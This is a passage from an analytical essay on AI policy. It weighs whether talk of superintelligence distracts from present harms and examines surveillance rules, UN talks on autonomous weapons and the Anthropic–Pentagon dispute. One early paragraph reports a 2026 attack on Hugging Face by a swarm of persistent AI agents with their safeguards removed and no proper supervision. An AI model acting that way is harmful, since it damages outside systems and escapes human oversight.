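| An ordinary technology | Companies would have a powerful new product, but most effects would take years | Hold companies responsible for damage and help people adapt |

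An earlier date makes the first two groups disagree more. If AGI is 50 years away, a government can fund research and study safety without much conflict. If it is two years away, those who fear losing the race want to remove obstacles to development immediately, while those who fear the technology want to add more. The date matters less to the third group. Most of its members doubt the early forecasts, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that adoption is slow would apply even to an AI that arrived next year.

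The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much framing matters even when there is no forecast to argue about. Everyone agrees that the attack happened. Amodei saw a swarm of agents that could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable, and concluded that the whole industry should slow down. Hattiangadi and colleagues hold OpenAI fully responsible for training its models to be persistent, removing many of their safeguards and leaving them running for weeks without proper supervision. They object to the phrase "going rogue" because it suggests that the models were to blame.

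These accounts are compatible. OpenAI could have been careless with systems that are also becoming dangerous, and a government could punish the carelessness without deciding how soon AGI will arrive. Hattiangadi and colleagues are less convincing when they call the expectation of AGI "baseless". They argue that nobody knows how to build it, because anyone who did would have built it already. That argument would also have applied to almost any invention a year before it appeared. METR's evidence that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic came out the day after their essay.

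On the day of the White House accord, Trump predicted that AI would surpass the Industrial Revolution, which would easily meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. But he favored a light policy response, vowing in the same announcement not to "stifle" AI.

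## Whether talk of superintelligence reduces concern about present harms

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX backed a slowdown in AI development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, a column for The Intercept, pointed out that their warnings came just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing. Lennard wrote that, whatever the executives believe, talk of existential risk (the risk that AI will wipe out humanity) is "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" of AI.

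In November, Hattiangadi and colleagues complained that the press, lawmakers and the public were preoccupied with the chances of an AGI apocalypse or utopia. They think climate change deserves more concern, and cite projections that AI will account for 3% of world energy demand by 2030 and that fossil fuels will supply most of the increase. Part of their case does not depend on distraction, because the race to build AGI would use that energy even if everyone were paying attention to climate change.

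The distraction argument is that talk of superintelligence causes present harms to get less attention or money than they otherwise would. The reduction could be in public worry, news coverage, lawmakers' time, research money or the number of people who choose to work on the problem. These can move in different directions. For example, voters might worry about facial recognition as much as ever while the committee that could restrict it spends its hearings on human extinction.

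### What the argument has to assume

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives dominate the policy debate and argue for regulating themselves.
- AI companies steer public discussion toward future risks.
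- Politicians write laws for future systems.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts people from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each supposed effect of talk about existential risk is real, whether that talk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. They think ChatGPT's success explains both investment in AI and fear of it. Executives also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing down the risks. Even if discussion is steered toward the future, companies seem to worry about present embarrassments too. Google, for example, took its image generator offline in February 2024 because its pictures were biased and historically inaccurate. Swoboda and colleagues also note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

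The paper goes too far in saying there is no evidence that talk of superintelligence increases investment. Sam Altman has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings with helping DeepMind get funding, though one executive's remark is only weak evidence. One of the paper's authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against existential risk and therefore has a stake in the answer.

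The second premise assumes that the two concerns compete. Suppose a legislature spends 100 hours a year on AI, all of it on present harms, and then starts giving 20% of its AI time to superintelligence. If the total stays at 100 hours, present harms get 80. If the alarm about superintelligence raises the total to 130, they get 104. In general, if *T* is the total time and *s* is the share that goes to superintelligence,

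time for present harms = T × (1 − s)

If talk of superintelligence takes 20% of the attention that previously all went to present harms, total attention has to grow by 25% for present harms to receive as much as before. The total could grow by more or less than that, so whether such talk reduces concern about present harms is a factual question.

Independent testing of AI systems could help with both present harms and the risks of superintelligence, but Swoboda and colleagues admit that some measures help with only one. For example, removing biased material from training data may reduce discrimination while doing nothing about a system that escapes control. A company or agency with a fixed budget would have to choose which measures to fund.

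### Three experiments on public worry

The most direct evidence on public worry comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), for which Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. February's experiment had 3,000 American participants, May's had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and June's had 4,800 Americans.

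One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their subject would differ.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings.

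| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Same | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Same | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Same | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Same | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
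| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Same | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Same | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if the value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P-values upward because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance.

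The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harm. Only the drop of 0.42 points in May fits the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in June. The June result deserves more weight because the sample was larger and each participant rated every statement, rather than one per category as in May. Based on the unadjusted P-value of 0.45, the true change in June could be anything from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The experiment therefore makes a large drop unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

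People in the June experiment also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact.

An experiment in which people read five headlines in one sitting can't show how a public agenda forms over several years. By 2024 even the control group had lived through a year of prominent warnings about extinction, so the experiments measured only the effect of slightly more exposure. Participants could also rate both dangers highly, whereas an editor who runs a story about extinction may have to drop one about biased hiring software. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

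In response to the paper, Arvind Narayanan wrote that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the opinions of individuals, which the experiments measured, from the campaigning coalitions that influence policy. He thought the argument had failed for coalitions too, because people working on AI safety and people working on AI ethics had benefited from each other's efforts despite their reluctance to cooperate.

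### What moves people to act

Worry doesn't always lead to action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages would make people act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking which of four randomly chosen messages was the most compelling and which was the least.

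Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. They did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked them fourth.

Because this method ranks themes against one another, one had to come last. The ranking can't show that messages about extinction fail to persuade anyone, although Trippenbach and colleagues call them ineffective. Three messages per theme is also a small sample, so one badly received line about an AI therapist pulled down the score for mental health. The messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well even though they also concerned catastrophe, so people may care more about how concrete a danger is than how large it is.

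Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, were looking for a campaign strategy. They take the risk of extinction seriously. They propose winning public support by talking about jobs and children, then pressing for testing, audits and liability rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If campaigners follow that advice, people who fear superintelligence will talk more about present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that the plan could get no further than minor measures such as age limits for chatbots.

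They also looked at Google searches from 2021 to 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023 but stayed low throughout. In August 2025, news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had been talking to a chatbot, led to far more searches about AI and suicide than there had been for "AI extinction". Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time.

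This doesn't show how legislatures respond. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public cares little about an issue, officials and organized interests mostly decide the outcome. Talk of extinction could therefore take up most of a committee's time even if it has little effect on voters.

### News coverage

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles that national news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to find 16,312 articles that reported a negative impact of AI and to sort those impacts into categories. An article could fall into more than one category.

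| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as overreliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

These figures are evidence against the idea that extinction dominated the news. They give some support to Hattiangadi and colleagues' complaint that people neglect AI's effect on the climate, but existential risk probably didn't cause that neglect, because it took up so little of the coverage.

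The count has serious limits. Allaham and colleagues couldn't access about three-quarters of the articles they identified, because of paywalls and missing pages. GPT-4o was also mediocre at sorting impacts into categories, so they reported only the six types it recognized most reliably. A front-page story counts the same as a short item on an inside page. Most importantly, they give one total for nearly three years, so nobody can tell from it whether coverage of present harms rose or fell as warnings about extinction spread.

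Two smaller studies compare coverage before and after ChatGPT. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), based on hand-coded opinion articles in Sweden, reports more emphasis on short-term risks after ChatGPT's release and little discussion of long-term ones. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports a shift toward warnings, with more references to unspecified "AI risks". Such vague references could make it harder for readers to learn about particular harms, and a count of articles about extinction would miss them.

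### Lawmakers' time

For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for AI-related terms in many languages, then used a language model to identify which of the speeches were about work. Its classifications matched a human coder's 98% of the time.

Speeches about AI rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of them that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches on AI and work therefore tripled as a share of all speeches, from about 0.2% to about 0.6%. Lawmakers gave more time to at least one present-day subject during years when warnings about superintelligence were common.

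But many of these speeches were not about harm. Of the responses lawmakers proposed, 55% involved encouraging or investing in AI and 22% involved regulating or restricting it. Chueri and Törnberg also did not record mentions of existential risk, so we can't tell whether lawmakers who worried about extinction spoke less about work.

American state legislatures also seem to have focused on more immediate problems. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that 44% of the reports by state committees on AI discussed misinformation, and that the reports emphasized unlikely but severe dangers significantly less than academic papers on human–computer interaction did.

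*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings did cover present harms, since one was about journalism and another about election deepfakes. But the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach argues that they influenced which kinds of regulation seemed feasible. If so, a hearing about a present harm may still leave out the people harmed, which a count of hearings by topic would not show.

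### Research, money and careers

The longest record is Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026), which used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, while ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213.

Silva concludes that safety has overshadowed ethics. Among papers on either subject, the share about ethics fell from 90% to 49%. But the number of ethics papers almost quadrupled, and their share of all papers at these conferences rose from about 5% to 6%. These counts can't show whether ethics research would have grown even faster if safety had attracted less interest. Silva also counts research on interpreting advanced models and preventing their misuse as safety research, so much of the growth in safety papers may have little to do with superintelligence.

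Silva's case is stronger on what safety researchers study. Of the ethics papers, 78% mention direct harm to society, compared with 11% of the safety papers. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. A student who would have studied racial bias but chooses safety instead will therefore probably not work on racial bias at all.

Nobody has shown how often students make that switch. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025) analyzed 6,442 papers and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, with a handful of researchers connecting the two. This shows how separate the fields are. To learn whether one takes people from the other, researchers would have to follow students through their careers or ask them what they would otherwise have done.

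There is less evidence about funding. Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a 2023 study of searches, policies and grants around the time of that spring's extinction warnings. Google searches for most well-known critics and organizations concerned with present harms held steady or increased. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for copyright fell by 0.3. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. These estimates assume that no unmeasured event affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely in a year with so much AI news.

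The same study lists grants to groups working on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, about four times as much per year. These grants make an immediate collapse in funding implausible. But foundations can take many months to change what they fund, and the study ended in 2023. Its author works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction than to those who focus on present harms.

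These counts all end before the fall of 2026, when Lennard, and Hattiangadi and colleagues, made their complaints. The news articles end in October 2024, the papers in 2025 and the parliamentary speeches in April 2026. Warnings about superintelligence have been much more prominent since then, so the counts may understate their effect.

### A study that could settle it for lawmakers

Researchers would need to vary how much lawmakers hear about superintelligence to find out whether such talk reduces the time they spend on present harms. They could work with organizations that already brief American state legislators. Members of the relevant committees would receive a briefing on superintelligence in a randomly chosen third of the states, an equally long briefing on present harms in another third, and neither in the rest. All the committee members in a state should get the same briefing, because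 legislators discuss what they hear with colleagues.

The researchers would publish a list of present harms in advance, then record speeches, hearings and bills for a year. Whoever classifies the speeches should not know which briefing a state received or, as in Chueri and Törnberg's study, which result would support which hypothesis. The record has to cover every subject, not only AI, because hearings on extinction might replace hearings on highway funding rather than hearings on AI's present harms.

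If legislators briefed on superintelligence spent less time on present harms than those who received no briefing, the distraction argument would hold for them. If they spent more, the two concerns would be supporting each other. Comparing the superintelligence briefing with one on present harms would show how much more attention those harms would have received if campaigners had used the same hour to discuss them.

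The study would have to be large. If 1% of speeches normally concern present harms from AI, researchers would need about 35,000 speeches in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.8%, even if every speech were independent. Speeches in the same legislature tend to follow the same events, so the study would need even more, and with only 50 states it could easily miss a small effect.

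Researchers could add a less rigorous test using the wave of warnings that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. They would compare parliaments before and after the resignation, in countries where the story received heavy coverage and in countries where it received little. But countries with heavy coverage may already have been more concerned about AI, and the attack on Hugging Face that summer had also given lawmakers a present harm to discuss.

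In either study, the researchers should record amendments and votes as well as time spent talking, because a legislator can repeatedly criticize facial recognition without voting to restrict it.

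## Rules on surveillance and automated weapons as a test of the distraction argument

Counts of speeches and articles measure attention, but people who worry about surveillance or automated weapons mainly want rules. If the distraction argument is right, rules on these subjects should have stalled where officials took forecasts of superintelligence seriously, partly because of those forecasts. Timing can rule out some cases, since warnings about superintelligence became prominent in politics in 2023 and can't have caused a deadlock that began in 2014. The reasons officials gave for a delay are also evidence, though officials may leave out embarrassing ones, such as pressure from companies.

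### Facial recognition and emotion recognition in Europe

The EU's AI Act bans some kinds of surveillance and restricts others. Since February 2025, employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only to find missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in serious crimes. Police normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority first.

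The act has large gaps. Police can run facial recognition on recorded footage under looser rules, and the act does not apply to AI used only for military or national security purposes. National governments wanted these freedoms for their police and security services. In June 2023, two weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, the European Parliament voted to ban live facial recognition in public without exceptions. The governments insisted on exceptions and got them that December. Parliament took its toughest position on surveillance when warnings about extinction were most prominent.

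The EU has since postponed a different part of the act, its duties for "high-risk" systems. These duties require testing, record-keeping and human oversight for AI that affects people's rights. They cover AI in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, among other areas, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026. The package delayed the duties for these uses by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by 12 months, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes. It left every existing ban in place and added two more. Employers therefore still can't use AI to read workers' emotions, but until December 2027 they can use it to rate workers'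 performance without meeting the high-risk requirements.

Officials wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the duties began, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The bodies writing the standards were badly behind schedule. The Omnibus was also meant to reduce the regulatory burden, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

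The final text suggests that lawmakers had concerns besides the standards. The Commission had proposed starting the duties once the standards were ready, with final deadlines in case they were late. Lawmakers replaced this with fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These dates match the Commission's final deadlines, so companies get the full delay even if the standards are finished early.

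Lobbying probably contributed to the delay in the high-risk duties. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the duties for both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The duties for general-purpose models still began on time that August. The guidance for model developers was ready in July, while the standards for high-risk uses were not, which is enough to explain the difference. The delay therefore doesn't show that lawmakers protected rules about powerful future AI at the expense of rules about present harms.

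Forecasts may still have had some influence. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told a budget conference that officials had once thought AI would approach human reasoning around 2050 but now expected it in 2026. Someone who believes this has more reason to worry that Europe's companies are falling behind, and so to relax the rules. She and her officials do not appear to have forgotten about high-risk uses, since they wrote a law specifically to postpone the duties on them.

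Britain is a useful comparison because forecasts influenced its policy more openly. British police have used live facial recognition since 2016 without a law written for it. The government began consulting on one only in December 2025, two years after it hosted the summit at Bletchley Park, but most of the delay came before the summit.

### Police, immigration and workplace rules in the United States

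Congress has passed no general law on police use of facial recognition. In 2020, members introduced a bill to suspend federal use, and they reintroduced it in later sessions, but it never passed. Congress had failed to act for years before its members began hearing forecasts of superintelligence. Some cities and states have set their own limits. San Francisco banned its police from using the technology in 2019. In a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested in 2020, the city agreed that officers would not arrest anyone on the basis of a facial recognition match alone. Police departments generally defend the technology as a way to solve crimes.

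Immigration agencies have expanded their use of facial recognition. The news site 404 Media reported in 2025 that immigration officers were using a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people on the street. According to an internal document it obtained, people could not refuse a scan and the government could keep the photographs for 15 years. A rule that took effect in December 2025 also lets border officials photograph all noncitizens who enter or leave the country. The government cited terrorism, fraudulent documents and visa overstays as reasons for the rule.

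In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced the White House budget office's 2024 rules on federal agencies' use of AI, saying it wanted to remove barriers to innovation. The new memo kept minimum safeguards, such as testing before deployment, for "high-impact" uses and allowed agencies to waive them.

Two agencies also withdrew guidance on monitoring at work. In a 2022 memo, the top lawyer of the National Labor Relations Board, which protects workers' right to organize, had proposed treating some intrusive monitoring as a violation of labor law. Her successor rescinded the memo in February 2025, along with many others, citing a growing backlog of cases. In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew guidance that had given workers rights over the scores that outside companies compile about them, saying it wanted to reduce the cost of compliance. Both reasons fit an administration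 that was removing rules in many areas unrelated to AI.

California's record offers mixed evidence for the distraction argument. Governor Gavin Newsom's decisions in 2025 seem to support it. In October he vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to fire or discipline workers, two weeks after signing a law on the most advanced AI models. He said the workplace bill was too broad and would burden businesses that used even harmless tools. The California Chamber of Commerce had campaigned against it on similar grounds. But in 2024 he had signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk.

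### Recommending a target and attacking it

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. One example is a drone that searches an area for tanks and strikes whatever it identifies as one. Targeting software only recommends targets, and a person decides whether to attack. The UN talks are about autonomous weapons, so even a strict treaty might not cover targeting software.

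In practice, the difference depends on how carefully people check the recommendations. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton research that found people rely on a language model's judgment even when they know it is wrong. A commander who approves every recommendation after a glance has the legal authority to stop an attack but is unlikely to use it.

The best-known accounts come from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* and the news site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said that early in the war the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to check that the target was a man. If the error rate applied to the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked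 about 3,700 people. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about five 40-hour weeks.

The Israeli army denied this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts had to verify every target independently. The army has acknowledged using a different system, the Gospel, to find targets faster. Outsiders can't check the error rate or the time officers spent, because the evidence consists of testimony and an official denial.

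The United States used AI heavily in its war with Iran in 2026. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Claude and other tools sorted through intelligence and flagged potential targets for commanders. Military Times reports that targeting software produced hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. That is an average of at least one target every 86 seconds, though planners had presumably examined some of them before the war.

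An American missile hit an elementary school and killed more than 150 people. Many critics suspected AI, but Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human error. Sources cited by Military Times said commanders had used outdated intelligence that did not show the school. It is still unclear whether anyone checked the target before the strike. Even if AI did not cause the mistake, software that produces coordinates quickly leaves people less time to notice outdated intelligence.

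*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September, describes a mistake in which AI played a clearer part. During the war, an intelligence report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Armed personnel prepared to board it, and military planes were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely and found that an analyst at a special operations command had written the report with help from a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

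The account relies on anonymous sources, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. If it is accurate, neither a ban on autonomous weapons nor a ban on superintelligence would have prevented the mistake. The chatbot did not control a weapon or recommend a strike. A rule requiring analysts to label AI-generated claims and check them against the original intelligence would have helped. But The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports officials' complaints that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards.

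### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. All 128 parties must agree to any new rule. At the 2021 review conference, before ChatGPT existed, a few military powers blocked negotiations on a binding treaty.

Much the same happened in November 2026. More than 100 countries wanted a new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pushed for negotiations to finish within a year. Russia objected, and the talks collapsed on November 21. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, says that the conference instead asked countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding. Stanciuc's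 *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026) says the talks will continue until 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

These talks are strong evidence against distraction as the main cause. Governments, campaigners and diplomats have kept the subject on the agenda for 12 years, and most countries wanted to act. The International Committee of the Red Cross was still demanding rules a month before the conference, in *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026). António Guterres, who had welcomed the warnings about extinction, called for a treaty on autonomous weapons in July 2023. The main obstacle was that a country unwilling to commit itself could block everyone else.

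Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as happened with landmines and cluster bombs. But the treaty would not bind Russia and the United States, two of the largest military powers, if they refused to join.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The American military began using Claude in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Claude was for a long time the only AI model authorized for classified work. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

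In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered his department to require AI companies to allow "any lawful use". Most details of what followed come from a later court opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) summarizes. On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on February 26.

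Amodei said in a public statement that today's AI was not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he did not rule them out for the future. On surveillance, he warned that AI could assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The government can legally buy much of this data without a warrant, so a promise to use Claude only lawfully would still have allowed some of the uses that worried Anthropic.

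On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude removed from its systems within 180 days. Meanwhile, the military used Claude in its attack on Iran, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*.

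The Pentagon gave three main reasons for the designation:

- Anthropic would not allow all lawful uses.
- It could change Claude's safeguards and the model itself.
- One of its executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, which made officials fear that the company might make its software stop working.

Press reports in the court record linked the executive's questions to the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

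Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws.

| Date (2026) | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court in California | Temporarily blocked the government's measures |
| April 8 | Federal appeals court in Washington | Let the designation under a 2018 procurement law stand during the case |
| August 27 | Federal district court in California | Set aside the designation under a separate defense procurement law |
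| September 25 | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law, by two votes to one |

Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that in April the appeals judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference with the military's access to AI "during an active military conflict". In its August *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), however, the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the record justifying the measures "slim". According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court found the designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

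The September majority held that the 2018 law covers the risk that anyone, even with good intentions, might manipulate a product so that it no longer performs its function. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, so the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably see such a risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets sabotage and deception and does not cover a contractor that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

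The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they apply laws that define a supply-chain risk differently. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower definition. But the California court thought the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its speech, while the appeals court thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

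The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to do so. The Pentagon has turned to OpenAI, according to Desmarais (2026) in *AI on the battlefield*.

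### What the dispute means for the distraction argument

Few companies have warned more about future AI than Anthropic, yet it gave up government business over two uses of AI that are already possible. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that such companies talk about the future to avoid discussing present harms. Anthropic's fears about the future may even have made it more alert to these uses. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei had listed government use of AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons among the dangers of powerful AI. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which have fought surveillance for decades, supported Anthropic in a brief (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

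Critics can answer that Anthropic objected to very little of its military work. Lennard complains that the debate about an AI apocalypse diverts attention from "AI war machines", and Claude helped choose targets in Iran. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reports that a Pentagon memo hinted that the military also used Anthropic's AI in work on nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare. The limit on surveillance protected only Americans. An AI barred from attacking targets by itself can still recommend hundreds of them in a day.

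This answer is largely right about how narrow the limits were, but it doesn't show that talk of superintelligence distracted Anthropic from the rest of its military work, which it chose deliberately. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argued that democracies should use powerful AI to gain a military advantage over authoritarian states. For Anthropic, the forecast was therefore a reason to work with the military. If that work caused harm, the forecast contributed to it directly.

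### Other reasons for weak rules

Most of the weak rules have explanations that don't depend on superintelligence.

| Rule | When the problem began | Most likely reasons for weakness | Possible role of superintelligence forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU exceptions for police | 2021–2023 | Policing and national security | Little or none |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | 2025 | Late standards, cost, lobbying | Added to fears of falling behind |
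| US law on police facial recognition | Before 2020 | Policing, inaction in Congress | Little or none |
| US guidance on workplace monitoring | 2025 | Deregulation, employers' costs | Little or none |
| UN treaty on autonomous weapons | 2014 | Military rivalry, consensus rule | Raised the stakes for major powers |
| Limits in Pentagon contracts | 2026 | Military control, rivalry with China | Raised the stakes |

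The judgments in the last column are rough because most of the private discussions behind these decisions are unavailable. The cases also can't rule out a small distraction effect. Distraction would be easiest to detect if a rule stalled without powerful opposition, but police forces, employers or armies had reason to resist every rule in the table.

Forecasts probably matter most when officials describe AI as a race. American officials told CNN that the country must not fall behind in military AI in case it one day had to fight China. In January 2026, Hegseth announced a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", according to CNN's story as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). A safeguard that delays a new system by six months may seem reasonable if AI is one military technology among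 many, but it is much harder to defend to someone who thinks the first country to build superintelligence will have a permanent advantage.

The same reasoning can weaken civilian rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, arguing that the United States was in a race with its adversaries and that companies needed freedom to innovate. His order singled out a Colorado law against a present harm, discrimination by AI systems.

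But officials can want an advantage over China without believing in superintelligence. The Pentagon started Project Maven, which led to its main targeting software, in 2017, when few people in government were discussing AGI. According to a speaker at a Carnegie Endowment event, every American combatant command now has that software. Forecasts of superintelligence strengthen the argument for racing, but ordinary military rivalry had already persuaded the Pentagon to pursue military AI.
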